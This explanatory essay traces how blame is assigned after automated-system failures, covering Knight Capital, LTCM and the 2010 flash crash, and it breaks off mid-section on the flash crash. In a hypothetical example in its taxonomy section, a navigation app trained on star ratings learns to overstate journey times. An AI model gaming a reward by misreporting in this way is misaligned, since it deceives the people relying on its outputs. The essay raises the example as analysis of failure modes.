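# Who gets blamed when automated systems and models fail: designers, inquiries and learning, from LTCM to AI incidents

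## What does it mean to blame a machine, its designers or the system around them?

When an automated system does serious damage, people want to know who or what to blame. Regulators look for broken rules, lawyers for someone who must pay, engineers for the fault, and reporters for a story they can publish quickly. Each produces an attribution, a statement of who or what caused the failure, with or without censure. Finance has a long record of such attributions, including those made after the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the "flash crash" of American share prices on May 6, 2010. The same arguments have come back in 2025 and 2026 over accidents involving AI.

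On the morning of August 1, 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital's order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, took in 212 small orders from retail investors and sent out millions. Within 45 minutes Knight had traded more than 397 million shares, and it lost over $460 million on positions it had never meant to take. The stock market regulator's order against the firm, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), contains enough detail to support five different attributions of blame.

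- The machine did it. One of the router's eight servers ran an old function, Power Peg, which kept sending orders however many shares Knight had already traded.
- The operator did it, the operator being whoever was running or supervising the system. A technician installing new code missed the eighth server, and nobody acted on 97 automated e-mails about a Power Peg error that reached Knight staff before the market opened.
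- The designer did it. Knight's programmers reused the on/off flag that had once activated Power Peg. Years earlier they had also moved the counter that made Power Peg stop, and had not retested it.
- The firm allowed it. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no automatic stop tied to the firm's capital.
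- The market made it likely. The SEC approved a new retail trading program at the New York Stock Exchange on July 3, the exchange launched it on August 1, and Knight changed its code to take part. In a market that runs at machine speed, a small slip grows before anyone can find it.

These accounts are compatible. The loss would probably have been smaller or avoided if the server had not been missed, the flag had not been reused, or a capital limit had been in place. The market account is the weakest, since the SEC gave the approval date in a footnote without comment, and the eighth server might have been missed even with a later launch. The designer and the firm also overlap. A designer is whoever chose the system's code, objective, training or limits, whether a person, a team or a company. Knight wrote its own router, so it was a designer as well as an employer.

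### Explanation, blame and liability

"Blame" sometimes just means causing something bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane being to blame for a wrecked harbor and a cat for a broken vase. Moral blame responds to an agent who did something wrong, which takes more than causing harm. In the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may well not deserve moral blame for it.

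The person whose action explains an accident, the person who deserves blame for it and the party that pays for it can all be different. An office worker flips a light switch, and the spark ignites gas from a leaking pipe. An electrician had noticed the leak the day before and gone home without reporting it. The explosion happened because the worker flipped the switch, but the electrician deserves the blame. The electrician's employer will probably pay, because the law generally makes employers liable for what their staff do on the job.

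"The computer did it" is therefore usually a causal claim, like the one about the hurricane. It is a moral accusation only if a program can be a moral agent, and philosophers generally reserve that status for beings with the capacities of a normal adult human. This raises the worries that nobody will be left to blame (the "responsibility gap") and that the nearest human will be blamed anyway (the "moral crumple zone").

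Some philosophers have held that blame is mainly a tool for changing behavior. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask where punishment or reward would change future conduct. This view clearly supports blaming designers, who can respond to blame, but gives no reason to blame routers. Critics reply that blame is a response to what a particular person did wrong, and that a theory concerned only with good effects could justify blaming someone known to be innocent. The dispute matters most for failures that no designer wrote into the system, because it is much less clear which choice blame would correct.

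Liability has tests of its own. To win a negligence case in an American court, as Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, explain, the injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage. Judge Learned Hand's formula for a breach compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the injury, P, times the size of the loss, L. The defendant was careless if

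B < P × L.

By this reasoning, applied loosely to Knight, a check costing $10,000 would have been worth making to prevent a $460 million loss if the chance of that loss was above about 1 in 46,000. But nobody at Knight had the $460 million figure before August 1.

The law also does not hold everyone in the causal chain liable. According to FindLaw, courts first ask whether the harm would have happened but for the act, and then use a second test, "proximate cause", to exclude some of the acts that pass the first. Lawyers disagree about whether the second test is about causation at all. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes the view of the legal realists, who regard it as a moral judgment presented as a causal one and would rather call it "responsible cause". If they are right, a court's finding about what caused an accident is already partly a judgment about who is to blame.

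A regulator can act without settling many of these questions. The SEC charged Knight with lacking controls that a rule of November 2010 required, and it dated the violation from July 14, 2011, more than a year before the accident. Knight would therefore have been in breach even on days when its router worked correctly.

### Four kinds of failure

An optimizer is a system, or a firm using one, that chooses actions because they score well on an objective. For example, a navigation app whose objective is a short journey picks the route with the best score. An optimizer can go wrong in four ways.

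A defect makes a program depart from what its designers intended. For example, a coding error makes a navigation app treat closed roads as open, so it directs a driver to a bridge that shut last year. In a specification failure, the program follows its instructions, but the instructions omit something that matters. For example, a truck driver asks for the fastest route and gets wedged under a low bridge because nobody included the vehicle's height.

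An interaction failure can happen even when no single program has a fault. If a thousand phones detect the same traffic jam and each app suggests the same village lane, the lane jams too. A learned-behavior failure comes from training, which adjusts a system's behavior according to examples or scores. If the company trains its app on drivers' star ratings, for example, the app might learn to overstate journey times without anyone programming or requesting it, because drivers who arrive "early" give more stars.

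The last example is partly a specification failure, since someone chose star ratings as the objective and left out accuracy. A rough test is whether someone reading the instructions carefully could have found the problem. That reader could notice that the route planner has no entry for height, but might not predict the padded journey times even after studying the ratings scheme for a week.

"The optimizer's own dynamics" means harm that arises from a system's pursuit of a high score. It includes interaction failures, learned-behavior failures and those specification failures in which the system's search found a gap in the specification, as with the low bridge. It excludes failures like that of a garden sprinkler on a timer that waters the lawn in the rain, because the sprinkler has a bad specification but does no searching.

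Real accidents can be hard to classify as either defects or interaction failures. The SEC described Power Peg as defective code, which makes Knight's accident a defect. The web engineer John Allspaw disagrees in part. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, he cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who told an SEC roundtable in 2012 that in many accidents each component works as expected but the components interact in surprising ways. That describes part of what happened inside Knight's router, but Power Peg without its counter was not working as anyone had designed it, so "defect" is the better label. The label matters for blame because a defect can usually be traced to somebody's error, whereas an interaction failure may involve dozens of designers, none of whom made a mistake.

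### Who is asking

Five kinds of inquiry produce most attributions, and their authors have different jobs.

| Inquiry | Question it has to answer | Whom or what its authors can name |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement order | Did someone break a named rule, and what penalty follows? | People and firms that the rule covers |
| Safety investigation | How did this happen, and what would prevent another? | Anyone or anything in the causal story, regulators included, without deciding who pays |
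| Legislative or interagency report | Should the law or the structure of the market change? | Firms, whole industries, gaps in the law, and the agencies themselves if they are willing |
| Internal review | What happened, as the staff understand it, and what should the firm change? | Colleagues, tools and procedures, but little outside the firm |
| Press account | What happened, and who is involved? | Anyone about whom reporters can get facts before the deadline |

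The Knight order shows how much a document's purpose affects whom it blames. Its only respondent is a company, and it does not name the technician. Knight settled "without admitting or denying the findings", so no court tested the account. The agency that wrote the order had also approved the exchange's new program four weeks before the launch, and it could not charge Knight for that approval.

Allspaw warns engineers against treating the order as an explanation. He argues that an internal review should first establish how the event unfolded for the people closest to the work, and only then recommend changes. (Many technology firms make such reviews "blameless" so that staff will speak freely.) Listing what Knight failed to do does not explain why its staff acted as they did. He would ask what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code. His criticism is fair with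 regard to the people, but he undervalues the order as an account of the machine. The order describes the flag, the counter and the eighth server, and his own questions depend on those details.

He also points out that American aviation has both a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and a separate investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, while electronic trading had only the SEC. Richard Cook, a safety researcher, argued in a comment under the Kitchen Soap post that a separate investigator would not be neutral either. He wrote that investigators list the causes they think someone can change, which is why air accident reports never blame gravity.

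Press accounts can blame the machine, the firm or the market, but they have little room to distinguish between them. On October 16, 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight Capital had lacked adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported this, but within a few lines it also said that the SEC had faulted Knight "for a software glitch" and that the losses underscored the market's vulnerability.

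### Judging after the fact

Everyone who judges a failure already knows how it ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to foresee than it was. In the classic experiment, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), students read a short account of a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814 and estimated how likely each of four endings had been. Twenty students who did not know the ending put a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% for twenty who had read that the British won. Across 24 such comparisons, using several stories and both true and false endings, people who had read a given ending always rated it as more likely than those who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

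Students' beliefs about who had won also changed which facts seemed important to them. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to the officers' having learned caution from early defeats than those who believed the Gurkhas had won. The same effect may partly explain the prominence of Knight's 97 unread e-mails.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people who knew the ending had to answer as if they did not, have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success with 890 people and two failures. One failure is *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues, with 431 Brazilians. The other reports its result in almost the same words and may be the same study. The evidence for hindsight bias in the wider literature is stronger. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports the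 bias in many experimental and real settings, and no discernible benefit from warning people about it.

Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment on negligence is the most telling one for inquiries. A city had to decide whether to spend $100,000 a year on a winter drawbridge operator who could prevent a $1 million flood. Under Hand's formula, the expense was justified if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students who heard the evidence without being told of a flood, 24% would have hired the operator, while 57% of those told that the flood had happened held the city liable for not hiring one. A judge's warning about hindsight made no measurable difference. The participants were 76 students deciding alone, so the size of the gap may not be the same for a jury or a commission.

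Outcome bias is a separate error in which people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when they know the odds the decision-maker faced. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a physician who chose a heart operation with an 8% death rate. On a scale from −3 to 3, twenty students rated the choice 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people and found a larger gap, with ratings of 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died.

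Baron and Hershey accept that when outsiders cannot tell what a decision-maker knew, a disaster is a reasonable first sign of a poor decision. A rule that predates the accident also limits how much hindsight can bias our judgment. One reader of Allspaw's post objected that the SEC had required controls on order routers in 2010, so it was clear before the crash that Knight should have them. Allspaw replied that the rule required "appropriate" controls, and that ten trading firms would give ten accounts of what that means. The reader has the stronger argument about the missing capital limit, which the rule explicitly required, but Allspaw's point is stronger for vaguer duties.

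Both biases affect how people judge anyone who made a choice before the disaster, including technicians and chief executives. They affect judgments of the router less, because people don't expect a router to have foreseen the disaster. Hindsight could therefore shift blame from machines to people, but not to designers in particular.

### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that blame moves from systems to their designers. If it is right, the first reports of a disaster blame the machine or the market, and later reports blame whoever chose the code, objective, training or limits.

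It is fairer to count a firm that builds its own software as a blamed designer only where someone faults it for one of those design choices. If every such firm counted as a designer, the claim would be true by definition, because almost any regulator's fine would confirm it. Faulting Knight for having no automatic capital limit would count, but faulting it for not having a second technician check the servers would not, because that is a complaint about supervision.

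The claim fails in a given case if the earliest accounts already blame designers, or if later accounts settle on operators or careless executives. It also fails if blame moves the other way, from a particular trader or programmer to the structure of the market. The hardest possibility to rule out is that only the authors changed. Newspapers write first and regulators a year later, and regulators can charge only those their rules cover, so blame may appear to shift to firms when nobody has changed their mind. The best evidence would be accounts by the same kind of author at two different dates, or at least by two authors who were free to name the same parties.

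## Who was blamed when Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private investment partnership for institutions and rich individuals that faced few of the rules that apply to banks. It was based in Greenwich, Connecticut, and began trading in February 1994. John Meriwether, who ran it, had led a very profitable group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. His partners included a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, as well as Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options.

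People at LTCM chose the trades and decided how much to borrow, using models to value securities and estimate risks, so the fund was not an automated system. Its partners meant to hold the positions that nearly bankrupted them, whereas Knight's router sent out orders that nobody at Knight wanted. LTCM's traders had often built the models themselves, so the designers and the operators were largely the same people. Someone who blames "the partners" may therefore be criticizing a model or a bet, and it takes some care to tell which.

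### How the fund made and lost its money

Most of LTCM's trades were bets that the gap between two related prices would narrow. In *Arbitrage*, a chapter of *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives the example of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that split the income of one oil group in a fixed ratio. Equal claims on that income should have cost the same through either company, but in 1997 they cost about 8% more through Royal Dutch than through Shell.

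Suppose the fund bought $100 of Shell shares and sold $108 of borrowed Royal Dutch shares. If a fall in the oil price halved both shares, it would lose $50 on Shell and gain $54 on Royal Dutch, so the oil price hardly mattered. If the premium vanished while Shell stayed at $100, the fund could buy back the Royal Dutch shares for $100 and keep $8. But if the premium rose to 17%, as it did at times in 1998, buying them back would cost $117, a loss of $9. The trade would then look even better to anyone able to wait, because there was now $17 to gain.

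Profits on such trades were small relative to the sums involved, so LTCM borrowed. One trade in government bonds and interest-rate swaps (contracts to exchange fixed for floating interest payments) made $35 million on a position of $5 billion, or 0.7%. The fund had put only $100–125 million of its own capital into the trade, so it earned 28–35% on that capital in eight months or less. In August 1997 LTCM had $126 billion of assets and $6.7 billion of capital, a leverage ratio of about 19:1. Between June 1994 and December 1997 that ratio ranged from 14:1 to 31:1.

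LTCM's trouble in 1998 started partly at Salomon, which had new owners and announced on July 7 that it was closing its American arbitrage desk. The desk held trades like LTCM's. Salomon assigned staff to sell them who did not have to answer for the losses, and they sold fast. On August 17, Russia defaulted on its ruble debt and devalued the ruble. LTCM owned little in Russia, but over the following days frightened investors around the world dumped anything risky or hard to sell and bought the safest bonds. This "flight to quality" hurt LTCM because it generally owned the riskier asset in each pair and had sold the safer one. It lost $550 million on August 21 alone and 44% of its capital over the month.

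In MacKenzie's view, the fund could have survived August, but a run brought it down. On September 2, Meriwether faxed his investors an estimate of the losses and an invitation to put in more money. According to Merton, the fax was on the Internet within five minutes. Assets that people associated with LTCM began to fall in price for that reason alone. "Hurricane bonds", which pay out according to storm damage, lost 20% that day, though hurricanes had become no more likely. Banks on the other side of LTCM's trades could demand collateral as prices moved against the fund. Because there was hardly any trading, the banks had some freedom to choose the prices, and they chose ones that brought in as much collateral as possible before the fund failed. This cost LTCM about $1 billion on one group of options.

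By September 20, when Treasury and Fed officials met the partners, bankruptcy was certain without outside help. The Fed feared that a default would make dozens of firms sell at once and that some markets would stop working. Three days later, in talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The old owners kept 10%, worth about $400 million. No public money went in, and the new owners had wound the portfolio down by December 1999.

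### The lenders and their regulators

The main official explanation came in April 1999 from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) treats excessive leverage as the central problem. The group blamed LTCM for taking on the debt, but put at least as much weight on the investors, lenders and trading partners who let it do so and provided no "effective check on its overall activities". They accepted balance sheets that revealed little about the fund's risks because LTCM's partners were eminent, its record was superb and the business was profitable.

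The Working Group judged that the fund's models underestimated both the risks and the effect of LTCM's own positions on the markets. Models fitted to calmer years had missed how far prices could move, how closely they could move together and how hard it would become to sell. LTCM had invested around the world, but nearly everywhere it was betting that the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. However, the group found similar weaknesses in the models of LTCM's lenders, and it insisted that managers ultimately had to judge how much risk to take for each dollar of capital. It did not know how large a margin of error LTCM's partners had allowed.

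MacKenzie found out by asking them. The correlation between two trades is near 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. In five years of data, LTCM's trades typically had correlations of 0.1 or less. To be safe the partners ran their analyses at about 0.3. In the crisis the figure jumped to around 0.7. As a rough guide to how much this matters, take thirteen equally risky positions, thirteen being the number of major ones LTCM held that August. The typical swing in their total value is proportional to

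√(13 + 156ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the swings about 45% larger, so the partners had added a serious safety margin. Going on to 0.7 adds another 43%. Even that leaves most of the disaster unexplained. The fund's risk model put its yearly volatility at 14.5%, or roughly 4% a month, and a 44% loss is about ten times as much. The individual prices, as well as the links between them, had moved far beyond anything the model allowed for.

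Six months later Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), also blamed the regulators. Its report, *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), agreed that the primary failure was the lenders'. It described a "halo" effect, in which banks had judged LTCM by its partners' credentials instead of doing the usual credit analysis. But regulators had missed the problem too, because each agency had looked only at its own firms and markets, where the fund seemed harmless.

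- Bank examiners concentrated on each bank's largest exposures after subtracting collateral. LTCM had posted collateral, so it did not stand out at any bank.
- The CFTC received LTCM's accounts in March 1998, showing leverage of about 28:1 and more than $1 trillion of derivatives. They were among more than a thousand such statements it got every year, and its staff checked them for compliance and found nothing wrong.
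- The SEC heard about the fund's troubles in August, but the brokers it supervised had done their business with LTCM through affiliates outside its authority.

None of the agencies thought its information was worth passing on. Only days before officials went to Greenwich, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, told a congressional committee that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money". GAO conceded that the agencies might have missed the danger even if they had pooled their information, since they all subtracted collateral before assessing the risk. Its criticism is still the more uncomfortable one, because the Working Group's members ran these agencies and their report had not recommended better coordination.

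None of this could support a charge like the SEC's against Knight. A fund could legally borrow as much as lenders would give it. The CFTC investigated two of the futures firms that dealt with LTCM and found no violation of its rules.

### The geniuses

The press had already blamed the partners by then. A month after the rescue, Euromoney's *John Meriwether, founding partner, Long-Term Capital Management* described him as having an "almost obsessive hunger for ever bigger positions". In a 1999 article, Michael Lewis, a former Salomon trader turned author, complained that strangers were portraying Meriwether and his colleagues as "self-deluded speculators", though the article's headline, "How the Eggheads Cracked", undercut his complaint. The opening of the article survives in a blog post by Joe (2011), *Michael Lewis' 1999 Article on LTCM*.

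Roger Lowenstein's book *When Genius Failed* (2000) became the lasting account of LTCM's near-collapse. Ron Feldman's (2000) review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, also titled *When Genius Failed*, retells the story as a fable in which sorcerers grow rich by magic, come to believe the magic is infallible and are ruined when it meets human foibles. Lowenstein concludes that it is dangerous to apply financial models to markets that "are not always reasonable". This is the closest the LTCM case comes to blaming designers, since Merton and Scholes had helped create the option pricing theory on which much of modern finance depends.

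Feldman enjoyed the fable but rejected its moral, largely on Lowenstein's own evidence. The partners in the book know that the future may not resemble the past, that rare losses can be larger than standard models predict and that their holdings would be hard to sell quickly, and they debate some trades for weeks. Feldman gives a more ordinary explanation, that a firm with easy credit faced growing competition, moved from bonds into shares and mergers that it understood less well, and had borrowed too much to survive being wrong. Even Salon's *The recklessness of the nerds* (2000), a review whose title matches the fable, explained that the "trick" behind the fund's profits was borrowed money.

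There is also little sign that the partners were knowingly gambling. *Long-Term Capital Mismanagement*, a chapter of the book *Risk Takers*, puts their own stake in the fund at $1.9 billion by its peak, up from $146 million in 1994. According to Feldman's account of the book, one partner went from a fortune of $500 million to owing $24 million. People who think a fund is reckless do not usually keep that much of their own money in it. Many observers called LTCM wildly risky afterwards, but MacKenzie found hardly anyone, inside or outside the firm, who could be proved to have said so before the crisis. That is what one would expect if much of the later criticism came from hindsight.

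MacKenzie argues against blaming the mathematics because models mattered less than outsiders supposed. Traders didn't need advanced theory to notice that Royal Dutch shares were more expensive than Shell shares. Meriwether would not make a trade until he knew why the price gap existed, which usually came down to taxes, regulations or who needed to own what. He told MacKenzie that this knowledge was "more important" than mathematics. Eric Rosenfeld, a partner who had taught at Harvard Business School, recalled using much simpler models as a trader than as an academic, and doubted that their simplicity made any difference.

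This evidence is limited because Rosenfeld was describing Salomon in the mid-1980s, and by the end of that decade the group had adopted more sophisticated academic models. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs at the time, told MacKenzie that the people making more money in that market were "the ones with the better models". The mathematics also mattered more in some trades than in others. LTCM sold five-year options on share indexes because their prices implied far more volatility than the indexes had shown. That judgment depends on option theory, and the options were among the fund's largest sources of loss. But LTCM used its own model of share prices for these trades, not the textbook one that critics attacked, and a good part of the loss came from banks choosing prices in September with the fund's failure in mind. A fairer criticism than "blind faith in models" is that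 the partners knew their risk model was imperfect but did not guess how badly it would fail.

### The imitators

MacKenzie places the cause outside the firm, in the imitation that LTCM's success inspired. Managers at other firms asked their traders why they could not make $2 billion too, and in January 1998 one new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. Traders deduced LTCM's positions from the half of a trade they could see, or found the same opportunities independently. By the summer of 1998, many banks and funds held overlapping positions that together formed one huge portfolio, which MacKenzie calls the "superportfolio". Some of them sold because managers took fright, clients wanted their money back or risk limits required it. Those sales moved prices against all the others and set off more selling.

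On this account, leverage explains why LTCM was vulnerable but not why prices moved. MacKenzie compares blaming leverage to blaming a plane crash on the fact that the plane took off. He notes that LTCM's leverage ratio in early 1998, about 27:1, was the same as the average for the five largest American investment banks at the end of that year.

The analogy is good but too kind to the partners, because a fund can choose its leverage, while a plane has to leave the ground. The Working Group recorded that at the end of 1997 LTCM cut its capital by 36% by returning $2.7 billion to its investors, without shrinking its positions. Had the partners kept that money, the fund would have entered September 1998 with about twice the capital, even after losing $1.8 billion in August. The comparison with investment banks is also too kind to the partners, since the SEC told GAO that the banks' assets were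 less volatile than LTCM's.

To show that imitation mattered, MacKenzie looked for prices that a flight to quality alone could not explain. One test uses swap spreads, the gap between the fixed rate on a swap and the yield on a similar government bond. Fear of bank failures should widen the gap everywhere. If holders of trades like LTCM's were also rushing to get out, the gap should widen most where they had bet on it narrowing and least where they had bet on it widening.

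| Country | LTCM's bet on the spread | Average, June–July 1998 | Average, September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Narrower | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | Narrower | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Wider | 17 | 23 | 6 |

*Figures in hundredths of a percentage point.*

This pattern fits the superportfolio account, as does the pattern in index options. Implied volatility rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points in the five countries where LTCM had sold options and by 4.7 points in Japan, where it had not. MacKenzie had usable data on nine of the thirteen major positions. All nine moved as the superportfolio account predicts, and a flight to quality cannot easily explain five of those moves.

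These tests show that something hit LTCM's kind of trade in particular, but not that the imitators caused it. MacKenzie acknowledges that a run on LTCM itself, with traders avoiding whatever they thought it owned, would have had the same effect on September's prices. The tests also cover few countries, and the French spread rose more in percentage terms than the Japanese one. Some of the evidence comes from interested parties. The price data came from Meriwether's next firm, and MacKenzie let interviewees review their quotations and made the changes some asked for, as he explains in an earlier version of the study, *Risk, Financial Crises, and Globalization* (MacKenzie, 2002).

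The best support for imitation comes from Costas Kaplanis, who in 1998 was head of global arbitrage at Salomon, a rival. He told MacKenzie that such bets had become "consensus trades" and that Salomon's own selling that summer had cost everyone who held them. His account and the price data make it likely that crowding worsened the losses, though by how much is uncertain.

If so, LTCM was largely an interaction failure, though between firms and not programs. There is still a strong case for blaming the partners. As Feldman points out, unusually high profits attract competitors unless something keeps them out, and economists above all should have expected this. The partners did notice, and Rosenfeld agreed that opportunities had been drying up "big" over the years. The firm also knew that other arbitrageurs' involvement would make its trades correlated to some extent, and two of its people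 had worked on studies of the 1987 stock market crash. Yet the partners assumed that when price gaps widened, other traders would see a bargain and come in. They tested the portfolio against an Italian default and the failure of European monetary union, but seem not to have asked what would happen if everyone with the same trades had to leave together.

The partners can fairly be blamed for that omission, which is a specification failure in how they assessed risk. It is harder to blame them for misjudging the scale, because they could not see their rivals' positions, and neither could the banks or the regulators.

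### Which way the blame moved

LTCM does not fit the claim that blame moves from systems to designers. The early press accounts already blamed individuals, mostly for their character. The official reports shifted attention first to lenders, then to regulators. Lowenstein's later book returned the focus to the fund's partners and their models, while MacKenzie examined the market around them. These differences probably depend largely on who was writing. Journalists had fascinating people to describe, while the agencies could supervise lenders and ask Congress for new powers.

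In a 2000 article for the London Review of Books, MacKenzie listed other firms' similar positions as one of three factors that had made the flight to quality worse, and called the evidence "largely anecdotal". By 2002, after more interviews and the price tests, imitation was his main thesis. He had never blamed the models, and as his evidence grew he focused even less on the designers.

### What people changed

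Most of the practical changes followed from blaming the lenders. Banks cut their dealings with hedge funds in late 1998, before anyone had published an official report, and asked for more collateral and more information. Twelve large banks and securities firms formed a group in January 1999 to write better standards for judging the firms they traded with, and bank regulators told examiners to look harder at how banks made those judgments. The Working Group recommended more disclosure and better risk management but no direct limit on hedge funds' leverage. By April 1999 it already saw lenders relaxing their terms again.

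GAO wanted the agencies to jointly assess risks that crossed their boundaries, and suggested that Congress consider letting the SEC and CFTC examine brokers' affiliates, set capital requirements for them and punish violations. The Working Group had asked only for powers to collect and check information, and Greenspan declined to endorse even those.

The fable of LTCM's geniuses led to maxims instead of rules. A blog review of Lowenstein's *When Genius Failed* lists "Beware hubris" and "Beware leverage" among the book's timeless lessons. Traders kept using option theory, and MacKenzie observed in the London Review of Books that the methods Merton and Scholes helped to invent went on working in millions of transactions a day.

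Traders responded to the danger of crowded trades before MacKenzie published his study of it. The big American investment banks almost abandoned convergence trading, and price gaps stayed wide because so few traders were left to close them. Meriwether returned to these trades, and by December 1999 he had raised $250 million for a new fund, with smaller positions and a risk model that allowed for the huge, linked price movements of August 1998. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investors again fled to safe assets, and his firm's return for the month was "basically flat". MacKenzie counts this in favor of his theory, because the people he interviewed thought that such trades then held only about a tenth as much money as in 1998. But Meriwether was also borrowing less, so the result fits the Working Group's explanation too.

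## Who was blamed for the flash crash of May 6, 2010?

On May 6, 2010, the crash and recovery in American shares and share futures took 36 minutes, and programs did much of the trading. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was down 998.5 points, or more than 9%. Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, puts the fall at around $1 trillion of market value, though prices soon regained most of it. In 1998, by contrast, people decided to sell the positions they shared with LTCM, and the selling went on for weeks.

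The times and sizes that follow come from an inquiry by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC. Investors were already nervous that day because of Europe's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company with a large portfolio of shares began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, and selling it protects a shareholder against a fall in the market. It trades only on CME Group's Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

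E-minis fell 5.1% in the next thirteen and a half minutes. By the end, standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were nearly back at their earlier level.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later canceled many of these trades as obvious errors.

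### The first suspects

At 2:58 p.m. CNBC published one of the earliest and best descriptions, in an article about a sell-off that was "feeding on itself". From 3:22 a Wall Street Journal blog discussed whether the cause was computerized trading, a technical glitch or a "fat-finger trade", in which somebody types the wrong number. By 5:04 the blog was reporting that people had settled on the name "Flash Crash". Borch, a sociologist who reconstructed these first hours, points out that the name hinted that "flash trading", an already controversial part of electronic trading, might be to blame.

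The fat-finger theory soon faded, and within eight days blame had shifted to one company. Barr (2010), in *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm?*, reported that Reuters had identified the big seller of futures as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The firm said it had only been hedging against falling share prices.

Many professionals went on blaming machines. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey from late June in which over 80% of American retail advisers chose "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions for long. Few of the advisers could have had data on what those firms did that afternoon, because the identities of traders in the E-mini market are not public.

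### How volume could feed on selling

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, released on September 30. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists it between a preliminary report from May and an advisory committee's recommendations from the following February. In 104 pages, the staff described programs interacting across several markets and two liquidity crises, one in E-minis and the other in individual shares. (A market is liquid if people can trade in it quickly without moving the price much.)

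Their account begins with the fund's execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and decides when to send them. It aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Tying sales to volume is usually sensible because a busy market tends to have plenty of buyers, so selling more at busy times disturbs the price less.

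The staff concluded that volume stopped being a good guide on May 6. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although hardly any of the contracts had reached anyone who wanted to keep them. CFTC chairman Gary Gensler said his economists called this "hot potato volume", according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

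A simple model, which is an illustration and not part of the staff's findings, shows how much depends on the reselling. Let V0 be the number of contracts that others would trade each minute without the program, and let m be the number traded for each one the program sells. If a long-term investor buys the contract directly, m is 1. If traders pass it along four more times, m is 5. The volume in the next minute is then

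V(next) = V0 + 0.09 m V(now).

Starting from 10,000 contracts a minute, the volume develops like this:

| Contracts traded per contract sold (m) | After 1 minute | After 3 minutes | After 5 minutes | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,500 | 17,436 | 18,031 | 18,182 (1.8 times V0) |
| 8 | 17,200 | 26,116 | 30,739 | 35,714 (3.6 times V0) |
| 12 | 20,800 | 45,061 | 73,359 | No limit |

The threshold for m is 1 divided by 0.09, or about 11. Below it, each round of selling generates less new volume than the last, and trading volume settles at V0/(1 − 0.09m). Above it, each round generates more than the last. The same 9% setting is therefore harmless when m is 5 but makes volume keep growing when m is 12. Because m depends entirely on what other traders do, this can happen without anyone changing the program or making a mistake.

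Kirilenko and colleagues found that trading volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. For feedback alone to produce that increase, m would have to settle at about 9.7, not far below the threshold. Some of the extra trading must have come from frightened investors, so the true average was probably lower.

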